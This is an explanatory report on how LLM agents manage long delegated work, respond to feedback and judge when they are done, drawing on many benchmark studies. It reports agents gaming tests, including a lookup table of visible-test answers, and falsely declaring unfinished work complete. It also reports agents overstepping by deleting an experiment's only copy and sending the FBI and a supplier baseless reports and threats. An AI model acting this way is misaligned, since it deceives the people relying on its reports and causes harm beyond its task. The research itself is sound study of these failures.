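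Failures usually began with a misread delivery. The supplier's confirmation email gave an expected arrival date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods were already in storage, although they could arrive later in the day. When the subagent couldn't find them, the agent only had to wait or check again. In its shortest run, Sonnet instead declared the business closed and emailed the FBI to report the $2 daily fee as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory once, before the goods arrived, and then sent the supplier increasingly extreme legal threats. After the same mistake in its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in ordinary text instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

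Deliveries took only a few days, so the confirmation email was probably still in the context window when the agent treated an expected delivery as a completed one. A larger window would not have corrected that mistake.

Backlund and Petersson argue that a full context window doesn't explain the failures. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window first filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped long before its window was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini, tested with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, did worse with the larger ones.

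These results are good evidence that the length of the input wasn't the main problem, but they don't rule out forgetting. Once the record passes 30,000 tokens, older messages drop out at every step, so an agent can lose track of an order on any later day. The note stores didn't reliably prevent this. Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never read one back, and agents with smaller context windows didn't use the note tools significantly more than those with larger ones.

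*Vending-Bench 2* is a harder successor from the same company, Andon Labs. Each run simulates a year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, with 60 to 100 million tokens of output. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. Agents have better tools for notes and reminders than in the original. Their score is their year-end bank balance.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra first in September, with an average of $15,515, and GPT-6 Sol second, with $14,428. By mid-November Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year-long run, whereas in 2025 every model, on average, stopped making sales before the run ended.

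Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, and a high balance now depends on much more than keeping track of orders. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, nearly four times the best score so far. Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth with $9,628, lost money by placing small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and it paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It also recognised that it was being tested and suspected that supplier failures and complaints were part of the test. Memory lapses also contributed to its result, so the balance alone can't show how well the model kept track of its work.

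### Planning and decomposition

An agent has less to keep track of at any moment if it divides the job into parts. For the website, the parts might be copying the files, moving the database, testing payments and editing the domain's records. While it tests payments, the agent needs only certain results of the earlier parts, such as the new site's temporary address, and not the server log that explained the missing photographs.

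*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GLM-5.2 on 104 everyday tasks from work, study and home life. The harness split each request into at most six subtasks. Each subtask passed on its answer and any files it had made, but not the full record of its steps. Decomposition alone raised the average score from 0.771 to 0.804 and reduced the number of tasks scoring zero from nine to three. The gain is small enough that chance could account for part of it. The average time rose from 28 to 38 minutes. Both conditions used compaction and saved results, because without them runs overflowed the context window or lost too much information to finish.

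Dividing the work also creates more points where details can get lost. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that researches a topic on the web and then edits a document. By the editing stage, it may have lost a formatting requirement from the original request or evidence it had already found. Their harness therefore keeps the original request available throughout.

Keeping track of the request doesn't help if the plan overlooks a connection between its parts. The agent could copy the shop's database and later switch the domain, do both perfectly, and still lose the orders placed in between because the plan has no step for copying them.

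### What subagents don't know

Giving part of the job to a subagent separates it further, because the subagent works in its own context window. In Karten and colleagues' harness, a subagent starts with a separate context and history, plus basic information about the workspace, and sends its results back in messages. The details of its work stay out of the main agent's window, and several subagents can work at once.

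A subagent knows only as much about the owner's wishes as the main agent tells it or the shared files contain. If the main agent asks it to "remove duplicate site files", the subagent may delete the site from the old server, unaware that the owner wants to keep it there. The subagent may also leave out important details when it reports back. For example, it might report that "payments work" without mentioning that it tried only one type of card.

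In Vending-Bench, most models gave the subagent instructions and never asked how the work had gone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often did ask, which may have contributed to its lead, but Haiku also communicated a lot with its subagent and sold almost nothing.

Larger groups of agents also have to coordinate. Osmani describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, first had agents of equal status write to shared files, with locks to prevent conflicting changes. The locks caused delays, and the agents avoided committing to changes. Replacing the locks ended the delays but didn't solve the coordination problem. Cursor then had some agents plan, others carry out tasks, and others judge when a round of work was finished. The company considers most of the problem solved, though Osmani gives no figures for how much work the earlier designs lost.

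In Cursor's design, the agents that carry out tasks don't consider the wider project, so the planners have to put everything relevant into each task. This is easy when checking 300 pages for dead links, since each page needs the same short instruction. It is much harder for the domain switch, where a subagent would need to know about the email service, the latest orders and the owner's wish to keep the old host.

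### Coherence over billions of tokens

Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single agent thread. The testers had early access to the model and used more than 20 billion tokens on practical projects, such as training models and building software.

Those tokens probably contained far less new information than you might expect from their number. The testers measured Astra's speed at 33 tokens per second, so a single stream of output would take about 350 days to reach a billion tokens, but they describe about a month of work. Most of the billions were probably text that the model read, much of it many times over, or the output of subagents working in parallel. An agent that rereads a context of 200,000 tokens at every call reads a billion tokens in 5,000 calls.

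The testers also chose the projects and judged the results themselves, without a controlled comparison. Controlled tests support part of their claim. Astra retrieved information perfectly from inputs of up to 512,000 tokens and completed simulated years on Vending-Bench 2 with the second-highest balance of any model. But on some ExeWorldBench tasks, its scores fell sharply as the number of steps grew.

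How well Astra keeps track of its work also depends on the harness. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the model has to work out as it plays, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. Willison reports that it scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and used compaction for longer conversations. The harnesses may have differed in other ways, but the model was the same. A developer whose agent loses track of a job should therefore check what the harness keeps between calls before switching models.

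## Improving work in response to feedback

Even an agent with perfect notes on the furniture firm's move has to fix whatever went wrong. This takes five steps: getting feedback on the work, interpreting it, finding the cause of the problem, changing the work, and checking that the change broke nothing else.

An agent can fail at any step of responding to feedback. Suppose card payments don't work on an online shop's new server. If the shop shows its "thank you" page even when the payment company rejects a charge, an agent that checks only that page won't know the payment failed. If it sees the error "invalid key", it may think the error refers to the customer's card and try another card. It may understand the error but not realize that the server is reading an old settings file, and request a new key, which doesn't help. It may correct the file but forget to restart the shop, which then keeps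 using the old settings. Or it may get payments working by replacing the whole file, but in doing so delete the address that the contact form sends messages to.

In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each model up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. On programming tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's retries were exact copies of the attempt that had just failed, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

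The researchers also had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 842 revisions in which the model changed something. Of these, 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% some of it and 22% none. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to give advice on side jobs and decline off-topic questions. The feedback pointed out that it had answered one about whether AI makes painting irrelevant, but GPT-5.2 still answered that question in every later attempt and changed only the side job it recommended. Revisions that addressed all of the feedback often failed too, especially on tasks with many requirements, because they broke a requirement that the earlier attempt had met.

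Small models may become more likely to repeat a mistake after seeing it fail. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models on tool use. Their most likely output never reproduced a failed call before that call was in the record, but they reproduced it exactly on 19% of items once the call and its error message were there. The paper attributes most of the effect to the text of the call, which fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that models tend to continue the errors in their own history.

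When several agents share the work, the agent making the changes can also fail to use correct feedback. Yang (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, compared two ways of organising agents on mathematics problems. With a dedicated reviewer, 86% of warnings pointed to a real error, against 64% when the agents discussed a shared solution as equals. But the reviewer's correct warnings changed the next solution much less often, because they arrived as separate advice that the other agents could ignore.

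### Speed, precision and truth

Signals differ in how quickly they arrive, how exactly they identify the fault and how far an agent can trust them.

| Signal | Typical delay | What it identifies | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler error (from the program that translates code for the machine) | Seconds | A file and line | The real mistake may be on another line |
| Test suite | Seconds to hours | A behaviour that failed | Its writers may have left cases out |
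| Numerical score | Minutes to days | Better or worse, without a reason | Chance can move it |
| Reviewer's comment | Hours to days | Anything from one word to "I don't like it" | The reviewer may be wrong |
| Market result | Weeks or months | A total with many causes | Something unrelated may have changed |

METR has found agents weaker at work that calls for judgment without fast feedback. An agent can try dozens of fixes for a compiler error in the time a person takes to write one comment. But if the shop's sales fall by 10% in the month after the move, the drop appears long after the agent has finished, and the cause could be a slow checkout page or the end of the gardening season. Even a quick score may need repeating before it is reliable. In a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, Karten and colleagues counted a record only if it held when averaged over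 eight runs with different random starting points.

The precision of feedback made a large difference in Yen and colleagues' tests. On one set of tasks, which graders marked against a list of requirements, they measured the share of requirements missed by a first attempt that the best later attempt met. Five models repaired 36.5% when they started afresh each time, 34.4% when told that the attempt had failed, and 36.8% when given a critique by a model that hadn't seen the requirements. When the critic had seen them, the models repaired 73.8%. Even a thorough-sounding critique may therefore add nothing if the critic has to guess what matters.

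False feedback can be worse than none. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept the agent and its instructions fixed and changed only what its search tool returned. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4o scored 65.8 with accurate results, 52.7 when the tool returned no evidence and 2.8 when it kept returning the wrong passages. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 44.8, 22.3 and 4.7 under the same conditions, but recovered to 39.1 when only the early results were wrong. These are older models, and a tool that misleads on every call is an extreme case. A server log from the wrong machine would be a realistic equivalent.

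### What a checker is worth

A checker accepts or rejects a piece of work, so an agent can keep trying until the checker accepts. Karten and colleagues' harness has a mode for this that runs a test after every turn and, if the test fails, passes the output back to the agent, up to a fixed budget.

Suppose each attempt is right with probability *q*, and the checker accepts all right work and a share *f* of wrong work. An attempt then ends the loop with right work with probability *q*, and with wrong work with probability (1 − *q*)*f*. After a rejection the agent tries again at the same odds, so the share of accepted results that are right is

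$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)f}$$

With *q* at 0.4 and *f* at 0.3, 69% of accepted results are right. A stricter checker, with *f* at 0.05, raises this to 93%. Keeping the lax checker and doubling the agent's success rate to 0.8 would also give 93%, so a better checker can improve accuracy as much as a far better agent. The stricter checker raises the average number of attempts per accepted result from 1.7 to 2.3.

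The same checker is less useful on harder tasks, because there is more wrong work for it to let through. If *q* is 0.1, the strict checker gives 69% and the lax one 27%.

The formula also assumes that every task is equally hard, but agents succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on half its tasks and no chance on the rest, which still averages 40%. If it retries without limit, the strict checker eventually accepts wrong work on every impossible task, and only 49% of results are right. If the agent stops after three attempts and passes the unfinished tasks to a person, 86% of the accepted results are right. The person receives 43% of the tasks, nearly all of which the agent could never have done.

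Often no checker exists, so the agent has to write its own tests. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) reports that coding agents struggle to turn a specification into a strong set of tests, and a weak set means a high *f*. An agent that has misunderstood the request will probably build the same misunderstanding into its tests.

### Self-correction without outside information

Around 2023, several research groups reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these improvements depended on experimenters using the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. This prevented the models from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

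When models reviewed their own work without using the correct answers to decide when to stop, accuracy fell. After two rounds of self-review, GPT-4 dropped from 95.5% to 89.0% on school mathematics problems, and GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 41.8% on common-sense questions. When the correct answers were used to decide when to stop, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on the same mathematics problems. Debate between copies of a model was no substitute for the correct answers. With nine answers per question, debate reached 83.0%, while a simple majority vote reached 88.2%.

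Later work qualified this result. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning before they reached an answer, and found that many open-weight models corrected them, including models with no special training in long reasoning. Improving a finished answer is harder. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, gave 34 models 1,000 problems from fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities, and graded the answers against checklists of about ten items. Over five turns without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When told after each turn which items were unmet, most large models passed 90% and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%, so their main difficulty was working out what to change.

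*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) let models revise their own answers up to five times and found almost no gain after the first pass. It recommends using the computation for fresh attempts or outside checks instead.

### Feedback that models don't absorb

Good feedback doesn't guarantee a good revision. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models up to ten attempts at each problem. After every wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. It was given the correct answer and, for some tests, a full worked solution, but the researchers removed the final answer from its explanations.

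Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then more slowly. It stayed below the ceiling the researchers calculated for a model that made full use of the feedback. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% below this ceiling on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3% to 8% below it on graduate-level science questions. For four of the tests, the researchers sorted the problems Claude 3.7 never solved by the cause of failure. In 63% to 100% of these failures, depending on the test and on whether the model reasoned at length first, the model did not take up clear feedback. Most of the rest came from poor feedback. The 100% figures rest on few cases because the AIME set has only 30 problems.

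Researchers still don't know why some errors persist after feedback. The models' confidence in their first answers, the familiarity of the topic and the number of reasoning steps all failed to predict which ones would. Different models got stuck on different questions. Repetition is part of the problem. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two wrong options when they could have found the right one by elimination. Jiang and colleagues tried generating 25 answers per round and discarding any that had already failed. This helped on every kind of task but didn't close the gap.

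Models neared perfection on RefineBench but stalled in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, probably because an unmet checklist item often states what the answer should contain, so the model only has to add it. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the model had to redo its reasoning to reach an answer that nobody had given it. A website owner might give either kind of feedback. "Add the delivery charges to the checkout page" is close to a checklist item, while "the totals are wrong for orders to Ireland" leaves the agent to find the cause and work out the fix.

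### Gains over several rounds

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much six models, ranging from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4, gained from submitting answers repeatedly. In one condition, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, its score.

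| Test | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without / with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |

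Feedback made a statistically significant difference to success only on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. The gains without feedback also overstate the models' ability, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. Counting only the last submission lowered scores on most tests, because models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. On every test, most unsolved runs ended with tokens left because the model kept submitting nearly the same answer.

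More detailed feedback can sustain gains for longer. On the tasks that Yen and colleagues graded against lists of requirements, Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of 30 tasks on the first attempt and half by the fifth. A third of that gain came on the first retry and 7% on the last. Gemini 3 Flash made 86% of its smaller gain on the first retry and none on the last. Independent attempts without feedback solved at most about 14% of the tasks.

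A model's gain from extra independent attempts was almost uncorrelated with its gain from feedback (the correlation was −0.08). On one programming test, the gap between the best and worst of four models was 11 points over five independent attempts and 52 points over five attempts with feedback. Someone choosing a model for work that will involve several rounds of feedback should therefore test it over several rounds.

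How soon the gains level off depends partly on how many separate faults need fixing. In *SynAct* (2026), agents used expert feedback to rewrite their working rules. The first round brought at least 70% of the best gain in half the settings, but in one setting the gain grew from 11.4 points after one round to 20.6 after six. A single new rule can fix one common fault, but fixing several takes more rounds. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) found an average gain on competition mathematics of 16.7% over the first 20 rounds and only 2.2% over the next 30.

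Averages over rounds can be misleading, because agents usually stop once they succeed. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gave two Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 software faults. If the rounds that never ran count as "no change", 80% to 95% of later rounds changed nothing. Among the rounds that did run, 13% to 21% changed nothing for the stronger model, Sonnet, and 52% to 59% for Haiku. Under 3% of rounds made things worse.

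Losing earlier gains is more of a problem when the only feedback is a score. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), agents chose training data for another model and then saw that model's benchmark score. One agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the score from 7.9% to 15.7%, but its score later fell to 13.5%. Another never beat its first valid attempt. An agent in this position should keep a copy of its best version so far.

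The record of earlier attempts also matters. When Yen and colleagues replaced this record with a summary, success on coding tasks barely changed, but performance on HealthBench fell by 14.4 points.

### Changing correct work under mistaken criticism

Suppose the site's owner writes, "The photographs are still broken," because their browser is showing an old saved copy of the page. The new site is fine, but an agent that treats the complaint as a fact may start renaming files that are already correct.

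*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested how five Gemini models revise their judgments after a complaint. Each model first judged whether a piece of code met its requirements, then received a complaint that named no failing case. The models reversed 12.2% of their correct judgments. Their confidence fell by about as much on requirements that the code met as on those it didn't.

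Bui's remedy is to have the agent write down its main claims, the checks behind them and its confidence before it reads the reply. The agent then follows a rule to keep well-supported work and ask for a failing case if the complaint is vague. With this record, reversals fell to 0.02%. In a separate test on finished reports and calculations, mistaken criticism led the models to spoil 55% of correct drafts without the record and 12% with it. After valid criticism, they still repaired 23 of 25 flawed drafts with the record, compared with 24 without it. Writing the record after reading the criticism helped little, and the models still spoiled 45% of correct drafts.

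Telling an agent to stand firm works less well, because it then rejects valid corrections too. When told to stand firm, Gemini 3.5 Flash left its code unchanged after more than half of the valid bug reports it received partway through a job. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore separately measures how often a model abandons a right answer when the user offers no new information and how often it corrects a wrong one when given evidence.

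Stronger models may need less protection, at least on some tasks. Gemini 4.0 Argon spoiled none of its 15 correct reports without the record and one with it. In longer coding sessions, however, it made needless edits after 58% of mistaken complaints, and the record cut this to 23%. Bui's simulated users mostly made brief, vague objections, and a real owner's mistaken objection could be harder to resist if it were confident and detailed. The weakness probably isn't limited to Gemini. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 changed 20% of its correct answers when asked "Are you sure?", although the sample was only 20 answers.

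### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent can also follow its feedback too closely. If the only test of the shop is whether the checkout page loads, an agent could pass by replacing the broken checkout with a blank page. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see and run tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then used the same features in combination, as the written specification required. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, so *SpecBench* measured reward hacking as the difference between the visible and hidden pass rates.

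The gap grew with the length of the program. In the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length. The worst gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. More rounds of work didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. One agent asked to write a compiler instead produced 2,900 lines that looked up stored answers to the visible tests.

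The lookup table is plainly a cheat, but much of the gap could come from honest failures to make the parts work together. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) separates cheating from honest failure by altering a test so that it contradicts the specification, for example by demanding 5 where the specification requires 4. An agent can then pass the test only by breaking the specification.

In the checker formula, *f* doesn't stay fixed when an agent sees the same test repeatedly, because each round gives it another chance to find wrong work that passes. The owner could guard against this by hiding some checks from the agent, such as ordering a bench with a discount code and then asking for a refund.

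### What training may favour

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model makes many attempts, the program scores them, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. A coding exercise with a ten-second test can supply thousands of scored attempts in the month it takes to score one attempt by its sales figures. Models may therefore get far more practice at responding to quick, clear signals than to slow or vague ones. The same training could also reward cheating that the scoring program doesn't detect.

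Some results fit the first of these ideas. On Yen and colleagues' two programming tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success over five attempts rose by 17 to 26 points when it was told only that its code had failed. On their tasks with hidden lists of requirements, six models gained an average of one point from the same kind of feedback. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 could improve its own answers to AIME problems, but it gained only 0.8 points on their broader set.

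The tasks themselves may also explain these differences, because a model can find a bug by tracing through a faulty program but can't work out the contents of a hidden list by reasoning. Coding practice doesn't guarantee the skill of using feedback, since the bare signal made almost no difference to DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash on the same programming tests. The models in Jiang and colleagues' experiment stalled on competition mathematics, where answers are as easy to check as in any other field.

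The evidence so far on cheating suggests the opposite, since Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in more capable models. But those models differ in many ways besides their training on checkable tasks. None of these studies compared the same model before and after such training, on equally difficult tasks with fast and slow feedback, which would be a proper test of either idea.

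## Noticing mistakes and judging when the work is done

On a long delegated job, an agent often has to notice mistakes that no test or person has pointed out. It has to judge whether its last action worked, whether new evidence contradicts an earlier belief, whether the task is still achievable, and whether it is finished. Each judgment needs different information, so an agent can be good at one and poor at another. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses similar categories for agents that work from images.

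To judge whether an action worked, an agent has to know what the action should have changed and check whether it did, because actions can fail without an error message. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose command to enter a code repository failed silently at step 2. The agent assumed the command had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save the site to the repository.

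To judge whether an earlier belief still holds, an agent needs to remember the belief and compare it with later observations. After the domain switch, the agent moving the furniture firm's website may believe that every visitor now reaches the new server. A new order in the old shop's database contradicts this by showing that a visitor still reached the old server, because some visitors' computers still have the old address stored. An agent that has forgotten its assumption will treat the order as routine and miss the contradiction.

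To judge whether a task is still achievable, an agent needs to know what the obstacle is and what else it could try. Another agent in *Failure as a Process* saw the message "sudo: not found", which meant only that a program for running commands as an administrator was missing. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder the task required, so it created one somewhere else.

An agent can tell that a task is finished only by comparing the current state with the whole request. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, describe a support agent that measured a customer's connection at 27.5 megabits per second and declared the job done, although the task required at least 200. The agent also has to check conditions the request leaves unstated. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* describes a run that counted as solved even though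 the agent, having run out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room.

The agent that renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" got the first three judgments wrong. It didn't check who had received its message. Two later observations contradicted its belief that it had asked Turner, and it acted on neither. It then waited 81 turns without considering whether a reply could still come.

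### Evidence that agents leave unused

Wang and colleagues, who describe that run, separately examined 95 failed runs to find where each error began and whether anything in the record contradicted it before the end. The runs came from six multi-agent systems, working mostly on research questions. The error typically began 18% of the way through the run. Of the failures, 42% began with a wrong decision made with adequate information, and another 26% began with invented facts or results.

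In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input but did not act on it. In 41 of the 60, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

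Noticing a problem rarely led to a repair. An agent, a tool or a checker flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and there was some response, usually a retry or a new plan, in 34. None of the responses fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief, so the agents soon got stuck again. Returning to an earlier saved state would have fixed the error in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the agents would have restarted with the same faulty plan or instructions.

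The language model Claude did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have no second set of human annotations to compare it with. People had previously marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and the starting point Claude marked was within one step of theirs in 59% of those. The systems are also older multi-agent designs. In one collection that supplied some of the runs, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 cases, and in 25 of these the harness gave a final answer that no agent had written. Such failures provide little evidence about how well agents monitor their own work.

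The most serious limit is that Wang and colleagues studied only failures. Successful runs might contain just as much contrary evidence that agents ignore.

*Failure as a Process*, which Wang and colleagues cite, covers 1,794 runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on command-line tasks. Of these, 1,184 failed and 610 succeeded. In half of the failures, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. The median failed run was beyond recovery at about step 12 but showed no visible sign of trouble until about step 16. Claude drafted the labels, and people checked and finalised every one.

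Agents recovered from at least one mistake in 71% of successful runs. Signs of an error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents acted on at least one such sign in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones.

This is much better evidence that using contrary evidence matters, although the gap probably overstates the effect. The count covers a whole successful run, but in a failed run it stops when recovery became impossible, often before the first visible sign of trouble. The annotators also knew how each run ended because they read all of it, and the failed runs probably include more of the hardest tasks.

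Agents were poor at recognising when a run was lost. The researchers identified this point in hindsight as the step after which they saw no correct recovery. Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after that point. In another 24%, the agent kept repairing the wrong problem for a median of 21 more steps, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. Successful repairs took a median of five steps and failed ones 12, so a long repair is a good reason to question the diagnosis.

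Agents are much better at noticing and recovering from mistakes when they get visible feedback. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, software agents, which had test results and error messages to guide them, still solved the task 72% of the time after a first mistake, compared with 19% for agents that operate a computer. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake only about one time in seven. The paper treats these findings as provisional because they come from smaller samples than its other results.

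### Would more repair raise success?

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must submit an expense claim using emails, bank records and an earlier report. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. Agents often made good progress and then failed because they missed an update or didn't check a result. In a purchasing task, for example, chat messages changed the rules and the budget partway through, and agents kept working from the old ones.

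The researchers divided the runs of five models into five-step windows and labelled the main activity in each. Recovery and repair together took less than 7% of the budget for every model. On average, working out what was on the screen took 15.5% and verification 9.8%. The researchers infer that more monitoring and self-repair should bring unusually large gains.

These shares don't support that inference. Suppose an agent makes five mistakes in 300 steps, notices all of them and repairs each in three steps. Its repair share is 5%. A second agent spends 60 of its 300 steps, or 20%, repairing the wrong thing and fails. A third notices none of its mistakes and spends no steps on repair. A low share can therefore mean that an agent makes few mistakes, repairs them quickly or doesn't notice them.

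*OSWORLD 2.0*'s results show that spending a higher share on recovery and repair isn't necessarily better. MiniMax M3 spent the largest share and completed 4.6% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 5% or less and completed 13.9% in the same setting, with one tool call per step. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that repair is harmful. A proper test would give the same model the same budget with and without a requirement to check and repair its work. The individual failures, such as submitting an expense claim with missing documents, are stronger evidence that agents would benefit from checking more.

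### Confidence before, during and after a task

An agent's estimates of its chance of success can be too high or too low on average, which researchers measure by subtracting the actual success rate from the average estimate. The estimates can also fail to distinguish successes from failures. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

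An agent that succeeds on 35% of its tasks and always estimates its chance of success at 35% is right on average. But its estimates have an AUROC of 0.5, so they can't help anyone decide which results to check.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

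The researchers then gave ten models 499 longer software repairs and asked them to estimate their chance of success again after every tool call. They expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Instead, every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

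In another of their experiments, each model chose whether to accept each of nine jobs, offered one after another. A job paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. The models' choices were close to rational given their stated confidence, but that confidence was too high, so many accepted jobs they couldn't do. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from their failures to accept fewer jobs and earned more. They improved mostly by becoming more cautious, and got only slightly better at recognizing which jobs they could do.

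Later models were also overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success at several points.

| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate 25% through | Estimate 50% through | Estimate 75% through | Estimate after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
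| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The agents' confidence fell during the work and rose again once there was a finished repair to review. The fall was about the same in successful and failed runs, and Claude's confidence fell slightly more in the successful ones. Stopping every run with a low confidence estimate would therefore end some runs that would have succeeded.

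Seeing the finished repair didn't help the models separate successes from failures. Their AUROCs were 0.53 to 0.64 before any work had started and 0.51 to 0.58 after the run. All three models' AUROCs were lower after the run, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair makes the reviewer more confident that it works.

Barkan and colleagues found that Claude models became more confident during a task, whereas Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude became less confident. Barkan's group asked the model doing the work how confident it was, while Kaddour's group asked a copy that was reading a partial record of the work. The studies also used different models and tasks, so neither result establishes a general rule.

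*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate with all three methods it tested. It suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents overestimated their own scores on average, but the error shrank when they had more information about the task.

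### Declaring unfinished work complete

An agent that misjudges its progress may stop before the work is done and report success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models, including 1,730 failed runs. Agents falsely claimed to have completed an action, such as a refund, in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs.

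These are shares of failures. The owner of a business needs to know how many reports of success are false, which also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If every successful run ends with a report of success, the share is

$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{reported success}) = \frac{(1-s)\,c}{s + (1-s)\,c}$$

where *s* is the success rate and *c* is the share of failures that the agent reports as successes. Across all the customer-service runs, *s* was 82% and *c* was 36%, so about 7% of reports of success were false. If *s* fell to 50% on harder work and *c* stayed the same, the figure would be 26%.

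False claims made up only 3% of failures in the telecom runs, where a simulated customer could check the phone's state. The customer's ability to check may have kept the agents from claiming success too soon, but the telecom tasks differed from the rest in other ways too.

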